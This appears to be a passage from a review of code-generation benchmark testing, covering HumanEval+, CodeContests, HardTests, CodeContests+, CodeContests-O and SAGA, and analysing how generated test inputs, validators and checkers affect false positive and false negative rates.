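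Pass rates fell on 156 of the 164 tasks, according to Liu and colleagues' slides for a 2023 conference talk. Besides the sorting bug, the slides mention programs that mishandled the conditions in the date task and programs that computed Fibonacci-like sequences too slowly. The slow programs repeatedly recalculate the same earlier terms, so the work grows very quickly as the requested position increases. A single larger number is enough to expose them, whereas many contest problems need a long input to expose a slow program. Whether these programs should count as wrong is debatable because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, most HumanEval tasks don't set a time limit, so the verdict depends on the limit the tester chooses.

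The stronger tests also changed the order of some models. The table shows greedy scores for the top four.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that WizardCoder and Phind, two models whose weights anyone can download, were better than ChatGPT and that HumanEval had failed to show this. The general fall in scores is much better supported than this new ranking. The evidence for WizardCoder is thin, because its lead on HumanEval+ was only 1.2 percentage points, or two of the 164 tasks. When the models wrote many varied programs per task, WizardCoder's average score was well below ChatGPT's on both benchmarks (61.6% against 69.4% on the original, and 54.5% against 62.5% on HumanEval+). Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on both benchmarks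 there, so its advantage does not seem to depend on the stronger tests.

### HumanEval+ and MBPP+ in 2026

The best models now solve nearly all HumanEval+ tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each of eight models five attempts at every task. Average scores ranged from 90.7% for OpenAI's o3-pro to 95.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 94.8%. The 95% intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap. On a benchmark of business tasks that the same researchers built, the eight models scored between 19% and 67%.

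Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 155 of the 164 tasks on all five attempts. The scores don't show whether the other nine are difficult or have faulty tests. The models may also have solved some tasks from memory, since the tasks have been public for years. Li, Ko and colleagues could not rule this out, and EvalPlus warns about it on its leaderboard.

Liu's group also applied the method to MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. To avoid badly formed tasks, the EvalPlus leaderboard uses 399 hand-checked problems from a cleaned version of MBPP that had 427. More recent work uses 378 problems, with an average of 105 tests each instead of 3, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026).

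Both benchmarks remain useful for smaller models. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 34.1% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and 46.0% to 71.2% on MBPP+. *No Second Run* (2026) uses EvalPlus to evaluate a newly trained 30-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. *dQwen3.5* (2026) uses both benchmarks for diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it strictly from left to right.

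When comparing models, the strictness of the tests may no longer be the main source of uncertainty. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested 27 wordings of the request on five older OpenAI models, and the wording alone moved a model's HumanEval+ score by 6 to 32 percentage points. *dQwen3.5* re-scored other teams' models on a range of benchmarks and usually came within about two points of the published figures, but in two coding comparisons the gap was about 13 points because the programs were generated or processed differently before testing. A lead of a few points on HumanEval+ therefore means little unless both models were run the same way.

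### How mutated tests came to reject correct programs

The main objection to mutation is that it breaks rules the input should follow. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this had happened in CodeContests. They had a language model write a validator for each problem and found that only 67.1% of the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests passed.

This percentage depends on the validators, which can be wrong in either direction. Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes missed a constraint, and they had no automatic way to detect this, so some of the tests that passed may also be invalid. A validator may also require exact spacing and line breaks, and a test that fails for that reason could be harmless. Still, overly strict validators probably don't account for all of the hundreds of thousands of failures.

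Wang and colleagues then checked the CodeContests tests' verdicts on 1.72 million labelled submissions from human contestants. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each of the 10,166 problems that had enough. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. Those tests catch nearly all wrong programs, but they are useless for grading because they also reject nearly all correct ones.

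The 30-solution rule did not prevent this because correct programs can agree on an invalid input, as in the summation example. Wang and colleagues describe a problem that asks for items to be ordered so that certain items come before others. The input must not contain a cycle, because a cycle would make a valid order impossible.

Suppose there are three jobs and two rules, "1 2" and "3 1", where the first number in each rule is the job that must come earlier. The only valid order is 3, 1, 2. If a mutation lowers the 3 in the second rule to 2, jobs 1 and 2 must each come before the other, so no valid order exists. Correct programs will still print something. One standard method repeatedly prints a job that isn't waiting for any other, so it prints 3 and stops. Another follows the rules from job to job and prints all three numbers. If the 30 solutions all use the first method, their outputs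 are all "3", and the input becomes a test that every correct program using the second method fails.

Even if each test like this rejects few correct programs, a suite of them can reject many, because a program must pass every test. Suppose 98% of correct programs give the same output on a certain kind of invalid input. A random set of 30 correct programs would all agree about 55% of the time, so many such inputs would get through. Each would reject only 2% of correct programs, but if a suite contained 100 of them and the failures were independent, only 13% of correct programs would pass. In practice, a program that fails on one invalid input is more likely to fail on similar ones, so this calculation overstates how many correct programs a given number of tests would reject.

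If Li and colleagues used the same 30 solutions throughout, those solutions would pass every mutated test. The acceptance rate could still be very low, because 30 is only about 9% of the roughly 330 correct solutions that CodeContests has per training problem on average.

Wang and colleagues name missing checkers as the second main cause. About a quarter of Codeforces problems accept several answers, and CodeContests has no checkers for them. Mutation probably doesn't cause most of the resulting rejections, because the 30-solution rule discards inputs on which correct programs print different answers, and that rule wasn't applied to the contest's original tests.

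Missing checkers are unlikely to explain all of the 4,000 problems, though. If a quarter of the 10,166 problems have several valid answers, that is only about 2,500, and the tests for some of those would still accept more than 10% of correct programs. Invalid tests must therefore account for a substantial share, unless problems with several answers are much more common in this sample or there is a third cause.

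These findings affect how to interpret the fall in AlphaCode's false positive rate from 62% to 4%. Li and colleagues inspected only accepted programs, so their check could not reveal correct programs that the tests had rejected. It also covered only problems that their model had solved, which excluded any problem whose tests rejected every program. The 4% can therefore be a fair estimate for the problems it covers even if thousands of suites in the full dataset are unusable. The results of Wang and colleagues don't show that the validation suites, which the 4% comes from, were equally bad, because most CodeContests problems are training problems.

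### Where mutation is still a good choice

Mutation works best when most small changes to an input leave it valid. This is often true of numbers, strings and ordinary lists, which are the inputs to most HumanEval functions. A short contract can usually cover any remaining rules for valid inputs. Mutation is less reliable when the parts of an input depend on one another, as in a network that must not contain a loop.

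Mutation can be useful even for contest problems if a validator already exists. The 67.1% of CodeContests tests that passed validation amount to 0.79 million, or about 68 for each of the 11,690 problems that Wang and colleagues kept. Producing more would require only a few random changes and a run of the reference solution, with no further calls to a language model. A team could reasonably use mutation to add tests to a suite, provided it also had checkers for problems with several right answers.

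Small changes to existing inputs are good at finding bugs involving repeated items, empty lists, negative numbers or an unlucky order. They are poor at producing the very large inputs that expose slow algorithms. They are also poor at producing an input that defeats a particular wrong algorithm, because such an input may need many values to fit together. Wang and colleagues make this last point when they argue that mutation struggles to find tricky cases that require understanding the algorithm.

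## What changes when a language model writes the input generators?

Random mutation rarely finds an input that defeats a particular wrong algorithm. A language model can look for one by using the problem statement to list mistakes a contestant might make. It can then write test inputs directly as text or write an input generator, which is a program that produces them.

### Writing an input and writing a program

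HardTests (He et al.) uses a problem about trees to show why the size and shape of an input matter. A tree is a network without loops, in which every node except the root hangs from one other node. Each link has a length, and the program must add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A slow program walks from each node to the root, link by link. A fast program starts at the root and works outwards, so it gets each node's distance by adding one link's length to a distance it already has.

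Both programs print the right answer, so a test can distinguish them only by running time. Suppose the tree has 100,000 nodes. If a generator attaches each new node to a randomly chosen earlier one, the nodes are on average about 11 links from the root. The slow program needs about 1.1 million steps, which takes a fraction of a second. If the generator attaches each node to the previous one, the tree is a single chain and the average distance is about 50,000 links. The slow program then needs about 5 billion steps, which would exceed most time limits.

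A model can't easily write this chain out directly, because it would have to produce 99,999 lines, one for each link, without a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can't write out a graph with a million nodes at all, because the text wouldn't fit in its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. A generator for the chain needs only a short loop that links each node to the one before it.

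Generators also make it easier to obey rules that connect different parts of an input. HardTests instructs the model to build such inputs backwards. In the earlier problem about sticks that cannot form a polygon, the generator picks the longest stick first and then divides a total no greater than its length among the others. In the problem about sums and a hidden ordering of numbers, it makes up an ordering and calculates the sums from it, so the input is certain to have a solution. The validator does not check whether one exists.

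Generators can still contain bugs. He and colleagues print an example from a problem about turning a number n into a number m by repeatedly multiplying by 2 or 3, where neither number may exceed 500 million. GPT-4o's generator for inputs with the answer "possible" starts from a random n of up to 100 million and multiplies it up to 20 times, but stops early only after the result has passed the limit. By a rough calculation, more than four fifths of the inputs it returns are too large, so a validator that checks m would leave few tests with that answer.

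### The four kinds of input in HardTests

He and colleagues give GPT-4o the problem statement, a reference solution and the validator, and ask for several kinds of input:

- **Direct inputs.** The model writes 10 small inputs itself, each no longer than 300 characters, by imitating the samples in the statement.
- **Range-based inputs.** The model writes a function that returns a random valid input, with sizes and values drawn from the ranges in the statement. HardTests runs the function 20 times.
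- **Stratified inputs.** If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model writes one function for each category instead of a range-based one. HardTests runs each function 10 times.
- **Hacking inputs.** The model describes flawed programs that someone might write, works out when they would fail or run too slowly, and writes a function for each such case. HardTests runs each function 10 times.

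Stratified inputs prevent a program from passing by always printing the same answer. One problem in the instructions gives two grids of 0s and 1s. A move picks a rectangle in the first grid and flips the values at its four corners, and the program must decide whether such moves can turn the first grid into the second. The answer for two random grids is almost always "no", so the "yes" generator makes one random grid and applies random moves to it to get the other. The "no" generator does the same and then flips one extra cell. This makes the task impossible, because every move flips an even number of cells in each row.

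Writing a hacking input often requires some thought about how the slow program works. In another example, the program gets a string and must keep deleting pairs of identical neighbouring letters until none are left. A slow program scans the string, deletes the pairs it finds and starts again from the beginning. A mirrored string such as "abccba" slows it down because each scan finds only the pair in the middle, and deleting it exposes the next. With 100,000 letters, the program needs 50,000 scans. It finishes quickly on a random string, which has few pairs, and on a string made up entirely of pairs, such as "aabbcc", which it can clear in one scan.

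Some hacking inputs are tiny. If the task is to decide whether a number is the sum of two positive even numbers, a program that prints "yes" for every even number fails only on 2.

He and colleagues tried the pipeline on 32,500 problems, and it produced tests for 81.9% of them. For 6.6% of the problems, all the supposedly correct reference solutions were wrong. For another 5.9%, the reference solutions didn't agree often enough, and for 3.7%, no input was valid. The finished suites have 39 tests on average. Calls to GPT-4o cost an average of $0.23 per problem, or about $7,500 in total if that average holds for all 32,500.

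### What each kind of input adds

To measure the effect, He and colleagues had three language models write 10 programs for each of 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. They also sampled 10 human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They took verdicts from Codeforces or from AtCoder's official tests, and counted programs that exceeded the time limit as wrong.

The table gives precision followed by recall, both measured on programs. Each figure is the unweighted average across four difficulty levels. In TACO, an older dataset, a language model wrote the test inputs directly.

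| Tests | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Human submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests, direct inputs only | 42.4% / 92.3% | 80.9% / 97.7% | 62.7% / 94.2% |
| With range-based or stratified inputs | 64.7% / 92.0% | 91.2% / 96.9% | 76.8% / 93.2% |
| With hacking inputs as well | 79.2% / 91.7% | 93.2% / 96.5% | 79.1% / 93.0% |
| TACO | 61.0% / 79.0% | 87.8% / 75.4% | 81.5% / 80.8% |
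| CodeContests | 51.6% / 86.0% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 77.9% / 86.3% |

With ten direct inputs, most of the accepted programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, were wrong. The generators nearly doubled precision on this model's programs and lowered recall by 0.6 percentage points.

Two slow programs show what the different generators contribute. In one problem, the program must sum the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A Qwen program multiplied every pair separately, which takes too long on a long list. It passed the direct inputs because their lists were short, but any large random list was enough to expose it. In the other problem, a row of squares has various heights, and the program must find the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A Qwen program tried every starting square. On random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so even a long row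 didn't slow it down. The hacking generator produced a row that descends all the way, and the program timed out.

The 14.5 points that hacking inputs added on the Qwen programs probably overstate their usual effect. They added 18.0 points on the Codeforces problems but only 3.8 on the AtCoder ones. On AtCoder, range-based or stratified inputs had already raised precision from 55.3% to 81.4%, and hacking inputs brought it to 85.2%. Most of the Codeforces gain came from a single difficulty level, where precision rose from 40.7% to 93.3%. Sampling may also have exaggerated that gain. He and colleagues submitted to Codeforces half of the programs on which the three datasets' tests disagreed, but only 5% of those on which they agreed, so disputed programs are overrepresented in the results. They didn't need to sample this way for AtCoder because they could run its official tests. The AtCoder figures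 suggest that large random inputs account for most of the improvement and that hacking inputs are a useful addition.

TACO has slightly higher precision than HardTests on human submissions (81.5% against 79.1%), but it rejects far more correct programs. If the averages described a single set with 100 correct programs, TACO would accept 81 of them and about 18 wrong ones, while HardTests would accept 93 and about 25 wrong ones. TACO is stricter partly because it has no checkers. For example, one AtCoder problem asks for the result of a division and allows an error of up to 0.001. TACO rejected a correct program that printed ten decimal places because the text didn't match the stored answer. Exact comparison also helps precision, because it rejects wrong programs whose output on the tests is acceptable but doesn't match the stored text.

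The choice of model matters mainly for hard problems. He and colleagues repeated the procedure on 500 AtCoder problems, using other models to write the tests. At the three easier levels, precision was above 95% with every model. At the hardest level, it was 76.8% with Qwen3-Coder, 84.2% with GPT-4o and 93.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet, while recall stayed between 96.9% and 98.8%.

### Do slow programs explain the CodeContests result?

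In the experiment by He and colleagues, 48% of the Qwen programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. The dataset's developers found a much lower rate in their own check, where 4% of the accepted programs they read gave a wrong output.

The two studies count slow programs differently. The 4% figure excludes slow programs. When the developers included them, 46% of their accepted programs were wrong or too slow. That is close to 48%, so slowness could explain nearly the whole gap.

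The close match is partly a coincidence, though, because the result depends heavily on who wrote the programs. Of the programs that the same CodeContests tests accepted, 22% of the human submissions were wrong, compared with 15% of GPT-4o's. Slowness contributes to this variation, since 30.0% of the language models' incorrect programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the incorrect human ones. But it can't be the only factor, because GPT-4o's accepted programs were correct more often than the human ones. A model that solves more problems also produces fewer wrong programs that the tests could accept. The average also gives equal weight to the hardest problems, where 89% of the Qwen programs that CodeContests accepted were wrong, compared with 7% on the easiest.

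Slowness is probably the largest part of the explanation. Oversampling of disputed programs doesn't seem to be the main cause, because 44% of the accepted Qwen programs were wrong on AtCoder, where no oversampling occurred. (CodeContests has very few AtCoder problems, so He and colleagues had to recreate its mutation method there.) Confirming the role of slowness would require counting the slow programs among the accepted ones, but the 30.0% and 14.9% figures cover all incorrect programs.

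### Comparisons with other ways of finding inputs

HardTests also includes smaller comparisons with software-testing tools. On 53 programs, AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, had a precision of 70.0% and a recall of 30.4%, compared with 100% and 87.0% for the HardTests method. Many of AFL++'s inputs were invalid, as expected from a tool that doesn't use the problem statement. On 209 programs, an adapted version of TrickCatcher, which looks for disagreements among repaired copies of a program, had a precision of 75.8% and a recall of 49.5%. The HardTests method reached 96.4% and 77.9% with the same model.

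SymPrompt, which prompts a language model to cover as many paths through the code as possible, had slightly higher recall than the HardTests method (94.7% against 90.7%) but much lower precision (62.3% against 95.8%). A short program for finding the greatest common divisor shows why. It repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder, and it runs all of its lines for almost any pair of numbers. But it takes the most steps when the two numbers are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, and the HardTests method generated such pairs. Across 163 programs, the HardTests method caught all 36 that were too slow, while none of SymPrompt's inputs caused a timeout. However, on one problem the HardTests method also rejected a correct program, because the input was so large that the program narrowly missed the time limit.

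Generators can help even when a problem has no reference solution. In another experiment, He and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a solution that tries every possibility. Such a solution is usually easy to get right but too slow for large inputs, so they used it to compute the answers to 10 small inputs designed to catch mistakes. An eleventh input had the maximum size and no stored answer, and the program being tested passed if it finished in time.

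Tests built with model-written input generators had a lower false positive rate than tests from AceCoder, in which the model writes 20 complete tests directly and a stronger model's solution filters out the doubtful ones. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, the false positive rate was 17.7% with generators and 32.5% with AceCoder, and the false negative rates were 2.2% and 2.6%. In one problem, a cafeteria offers up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, and the program must find the most expensive permitted combination. AceCoder's tests had at most five dishes of each kind, so a slow program that tried every combination passed.

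### Generators and validators that correct each other

In HardTests, the validator discards bad inputs, but the generator that made them doesn't change. Wang and colleagues used the validator's error messages to repair the generator. Their dataset, CodeContests+, replaces the mutated tests of CodeContests with tests from two agents. Each agent is a language model that writes code, receives the code's error messages and revises it.

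The generator agent writes a program with adjustable settings, along with about 20 commands that run it with different values. For a problem about connecting buildings in a garden, the settings control the garden's size, the number of buildings and their arrangement, such as "corners", "line" or "block". The same command always produces the same test, and adding a meaningless label to it produces a new random one. Running every command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each five times gives 98.

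The two agents work together as follows:

1. The validator agent writes a validator based on the problem statement.
2. The system runs the validator on the sample inputs in the statement. If it rejects one, the agent gets the error message and corrects the validator.
3. The generator agent lists the rules for valid inputs and the mistakes that contestants might make, then writes the generator and its commands.
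4. The system runs the commands and passes every input to the validator.
5. If an input breaks a rule, the generator agent gets a report of which rule it broke and, where possible, on which line. It then revises the generator, and the system returns to step 4.

Step 2 can reveal a validator that is too strict, but not one that is missing a rule. Wang and colleagues print a validator with such a gap, for a problem about colouring a map on which no two countries overlap. It checks whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another and whether any borders cross. Two countries with identical borders overlap completely but pass both checks, so the validator would accept them. People make such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a leading competition for university teams.

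A third agent provides a checker for every problem. It picks a ready-made one if the problem has a single right answer and writes a new one otherwise. The system tries each checker on the sample outputs, which should pass.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeContests+ on the same 1.72 million labelled submissions that had exposed the invalid tests in CodeContests. They counted the problems on which the true positive rate and the true negative rate both exceeded a threshold, using several thresholds. With five runs of each command, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests. With a single run, it had over 80% more while using only a quarter as many tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from better tests and checkers rather than from more tests. Much of it must also come from accepting correct programs that the old tests had wrongly rejected.

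### Agreement in place of a validator

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses generators and error messages, but has no validator. For every problem, a model writes one generator for 80 regular inputs and another for 20 extreme ones. The system keeps an input if two known correct solutions give the same output. Otherwise the model gets the error and may revise the generator, up to three times. The dataset covers 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

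Their instructions give the model some difficult shapes to use. For trees, they suggest a chain, a star in which all the other nodes hang from one centre, and a tree that branches in two at every node. Another suggestion is to replace each node of the branching tree with a chain, which makes the tree both wide and deep. For problems about divisors, the instructions include a pointer to a published list of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Experienced problem-setters know these constructions, and supplying them takes almost no effort.

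Like the 30-solution rule in CodeContests, this check can let invalid inputs through, but it doesn't depend on a model's list of the rules, which may be incomplete. This check and one based on such a list fail in different ways, so a dataset can sensibly use both, as HardTests does.

Fu and colleagues also measured how hard it is to write checkers. They sampled 700 problems with several right answers and considered a checker valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 generated tests. The model's first attempt was valid for 334 problems. A second call, in which the model reviewed and repaired the checker, raised this to 426, leaving about 39% of the problems without a valid one.

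Fu and colleagues report overall true positive and true negative rates of 91.4% and 87.8%, but these results aren't comparable with those of the other projects. They say that they labelled a program correct if it passed a combined set of tests that included their own. Under that rule, every correct program passes their tests, so the true positive rate has to be 100%. The reported 91.4% must therefore be based on some other definition.

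### Feedback from correct and wrong programs

A validator can flag a generator agent's invalid inputs, but not valid inputs that are useless. To avoid useless inputs, the agent needs feedback on which programs the tests judge wrongly. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides this feedback using the human solutions in CodeContests, which has an average of 309 correct and 594 incorrect programs per problem after cleaning.

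GPT-5 first writes a generator, its commands and a checker. The system runs the resulting tests on the known programs and reports to the model any correct programs the tests rejected, wrong programs they accepted, and crashes. The model looks for the causes and edits the relevant parts of the generator instead of rewriting it all. It can also replace commands that contribute little, add new ones and correct the checker. The process stops when the tests accept at least 95% of the correct programs and reject at least 90% of the wrong ones, or after three rounds.

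The table shows average rates on about 11 million programs.

| Tests | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, one run per command | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, five runs per command | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, after one round | 89.2% | 89.6% |
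| CodeContests-O, after two rounds | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| CodeContests-O, after three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% |

Feedback reduced the share of correct programs that the tests rejected from 14.0% to 10.6%, almost entirely in the first round. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted fell from 10.6% to 9.1%, mostly in the second and third rounds. The timing probably differs because a broken generator or checker shows up at once by rejecting many correct programs, whereas each remaining wrong program needs a particular input to expose it. The final suites have about 40 tests per problem, fewer than half as many as the five-run version of CodeContests+.

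These gains are modest and may not fully carry over to new programs. Cai and colleagues measured the rates on the same programs that had supplied the feedback, so the model could adapt the tests to those programs' mistakes. Wrong labels could also mislead the model. If the contest site missed a bug in a program, a test that exposes the bug looks faulty, and the model may remove it.

Some of the figures for the older datasets are hard to reconcile with other studies. Wang and colleagues found that CodeContests' tests reject at least 90% of the correct programs on 4,000 of 10,166 problems. If so, the true positive rate averaged over all 10,166 problems can't exceed 65%, yet the table gives 85.2%. Cai and colleagues discarded supposedly correct programs that failed a problem's public tests, and they seem to have used checkers with the older datasets too, which would explain part of the difference.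 Their 68.1% for HardTests is also far below the recall of over 90% that He and colleagues reported.

### Feedback from programs that a model has broken on purpose

Many problems don't come with hundreds of wrong human solutions. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses wrong programs written by the language model Kimi K2. The resulting dataset, RobustTests, extends the CodeContests+ tests for about 3,300 medium-difficulty problems.

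The model receives a correct solution and writes versions of it with subtle faults, using nine calls per problem. The system runs these versions on the existing tests and keeps those that pass some tests and fail others. If several fail the same tests, it keeps only one. The model then receives the faulty programs in batches and writes tests that a correct program should pass and at least one faulty program should fail. It writes the test inputs without using a generator. A validator checks the inputs, and the reference solution supplies the answers. The system drops any test that no faulty program fails.

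The last step selects about 40 tests from the combined old and new ones. The system records which faulty programs fail each test and groups tests with similar records. It then takes one test from each group in turn, so that the selection covers many different faults.

One example problem had 177 existing tests and 12 usable faulty programs. The model wrote 75 new tests. The validator rejected two tests, and two more were removed because they exposed no faults, which left 248 for the final selection.

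The system keeps a faulty program only if it fails an existing test. It discards wrong programs that pass every existing test because it can't distinguish them from correct ones, even though these are the programs new tests ought to catch. The new tests can therefore reduce false positives only indirectly, by catching other programs with similar faults or by making a small selection of tests more varied. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem because their labels come from contest sites, not from the tests they are trying to improve. Zhang and colleagues support their method with training results and a 7% rise in a measure of test variety, neither of which directly measures how many wrong programs the tests accept.

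Writing inputs directly also produced many invalid ones. The validators rejected about 30% of roughly 200 raw tests per problem, and Zhang and colleagues inspected the remaining tests and found that about 10% were still invalid. If invalid tests were spread evenly, a suite of 40 would contain about four.

One of the tests printed as an illustration is also invalid. The problem gives a tree and, for each node, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program must find the length of each link, which the problem statement guarantees is a whole number. The test has six nodes in a row with the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. Moving from the first node to the second brings five nodes closer by the length of the first link and takes one node further away by the same amount, so the sum must fall by four times that length. It falls by 3, which makes the first link three quarters of a unit long.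 The validator checks that the network is a tree and that the sums are within range, but not that suitable lengths exist. A generator that chose whole-number lengths first and calculated the sums from them could not have produced this input.

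## Why do more tests of the same kind stop helping?

Running an input generator again takes very little compute, so HardTests could easily run its generators 10,000 times per problem instead of 10 or 20. Some wrong programs would still pass. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation that is only partly right. It also presents SAGA, a method for finding other kinds of test by studying people's solutions and mistakes. SAGA is a separate project from the agentic verifier of 2026.

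### Detection rate and verifier accuracy

Ma and colleagues measure a suite's strength in two ways. The detection rate is the chance that a suite catches a given wrong program by making it fail at least one test. The average over a collection of wrong programs is the suite's true negative rate on that collection. Verifier accuracy is the percentage of problems whose suite catches every known wrong program for that problem.

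If a problem has 40 known wrong programs and the suite catches 39, the average detection rate is 97.5% but the verifier accuracy is 0. Verifier accuracy therefore tends to fall as researchers collect more wrong programs. Neither measure includes correct programs, so a suite that rejected every program would score 100% on both.

To compare methods, Ma and colleagues built TCGBench, a collection of 1,840 recent problems from AtCoder, Codeforces and the Chinese site Nowcoder. Each problem has about 37 wrong human submissions on average. On the AtCoder problems, tests that a language model wrote out in full had a verifier accuracy of 11.3% with 50 tests per problem, partly because many of the tests were invalid or had wrong answers. Random inputs with answers from a reference solution reached 23.4%, so they missed at least one known wrong program on about three quarters of the problems.

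### The argument from correlated tests

Suppose each test has a probability p of catching a given wrong program. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1−p)^n, so at least one catches it with probability 1−(1−p)^n. With p = 0.1, ten tests catch the program 65% of the time, and 100 tests almost always do.

Ma and colleagues argue that tests from one generator are not independent, because they tend to catch the same bugs. They borrow a formula from survey sampling, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. If ρ is the average correlation between tests, n tests are worth only

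n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so the detection rate levels off near 1−(1−p)^(1/ρ). The table shows the result for p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2.

| Tests | Effective number | Detection rate by the formula | Detection rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 31% | 65% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 40% | over 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 41% | 100% |

By this formula, running more tests after the first 100 could add at most slightly more than one percentage point, however many are run. Ma and colleagues found that detection rates for random inputs on TCGBench flatten out, and they take this as confirmation.

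### Where the plateau comes from

The formula does not work for a single program. If the generator draws each input independently, p is the share of its possible inputs that expose the bug, weighted by how often it produces them, and the chance that n tests all miss the bug is exactly (1−p)^n. Unless p is zero, the chance of catching the bug therefore approaches 1 as n grows. If one input in a thousand exposes the bug, 100 tests will miss it about 90% of the time, but 10,000 tests will almost never miss it.

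The correlation appears when we average over many programs. If a test catches a randomly chosen wrong program, that program probably has an obvious bug, so the other tests will probably catch it too. Here ρ measures how much p varies from program to program. (It equals the variance of p divided by m(1−m), where m is the average of p.)

In an invented collection of bugs, half have p = 0.2, 30% have p = 0.001, and the generator never reaches the remaining 20%. The average p is about 0.1 and ρ is about 0.11. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction for these values.

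| Tests | Easy bugs caught | Rare bugs caught | Actual average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 45% | 41% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 53% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 69% | 61% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 80% | 62% |

The average would seem to level off on a chart that stopped at 100 tests, because by then the tests have found the easy bugs and have barely begun to find the rare ones. By 1,000 tests, the average has passed the formula's ceiling, which Ma and colleagues describe as an approximate upper bound.

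The true limit is the share of bugs that the generator can reach at all, and the average p and the correlation don't determine it either. If half of the bugs had p = 0.2 and the generator never reached the other half, both values would be almost the same as before, but the limit would be 50% instead of 80%.

For a dataset builder, running the same generator many more times is worth it to catch rare bugs, but catching unreachable ones requires a different generator. In the tree problem from HardTests, the random generator could in theory produce the long chain that exposes the slow program, but this is so unlikely that p is effectively zero.

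Tests of a single program are correlated in one situation, when they all come from the same generator script. A language model usually writes this script only once, so if the script leaves out the case that exposes a bug, every test misses that bug. Asking the model for a new script may help, but rerunning the old one doesn't.

Combining generators from different models seems to help for the same reason. Ma and colleagues mixed random inputs from two models and averaged verifier accuracy over suites of up to 50 tests. On Codeforces problems, the average was 20% with DeepSeek-V3 alone, 17% with Qwen2.5-72B alone and 26% with the mixture. Each model's inputs presumably expose some bugs that the other's don't.

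### How SAGA uses human solutions and mistakes

SAGA looks for unreached bugs by giving a language model examples of how people solved the problem and how they failed. It uses two kinds of material:

- **Correct solutions.** The model studies ten accepted solutions from different users and works out which special cases they guard against. It then states these cases as explicit conditions. In an example about pairs of players numbered from 1 to N, the cases to test include the pairs (1, 2) and (N, N−1), at either end of the range.
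- **Corrected mistakes.** SAGA pairs a user's accepted solution with the same user's last wrong attempt before it. The model compares the two programs and looks for inputs on which they behave differently. Such programs are often nearly identical, so the difference between them points to the bug.

The model then writes scripts that generate inputs, explains what each script is meant to test, and adds code that checks the inputs against the problem's rules. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

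Ma and colleagues made their main comparison on TCGBench-Lite, a subset of 270 problems with about 41 wrong submissions each. All the methods in the table used DeepSeek-V3 and 50 tests per problem. In TestChain, a language model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs.

| Method | Average detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus | 71.1% | 15.2% |
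| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA, corrected mistakes only | 88.2% | 26.7% |
| SAGA, both | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA's verifier accuracy was nearly double that of random inputs. On the AtCoder part of the full TCGBench, 50 SAGA tests also beat 100 random ones, with an average detection rate of 93.8% against 82.9%. EvalPlus's verifier accuracy was under 6% on hard problems, compared with 38% on easy ones. This is consistent with the problems mutation caused with contest inputs in CodeContests.

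Adding correct human solutions did not make up for removing corrected human mistakes. When Ma and colleagues removed the corrected mistakes and doubled the number of correct solutions, verifier accuracy on Codeforces problems fell from 47.1% to 38.7%.

SAGA's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the mistakes it analyzed appear to come from the same collection as the wrong programs used to score it. But this overlap can't explain most of the gain, since the version that used only correct solutions still beat random inputs by 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for SAGA.

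Even with SAGA, the tests missed at least one known wrong program on two thirds of the problems. If every wrong program had the same independent 90.6% chance of being caught, a suite would catch all 41 wrong programs on fewer than 2% of problems. The suites did so on 32.6%, so the misses are concentrated in certain problems. Where SAGA missed any programs, it missed about six on average. Some problems probably need a kind of input that its scripts never produce.

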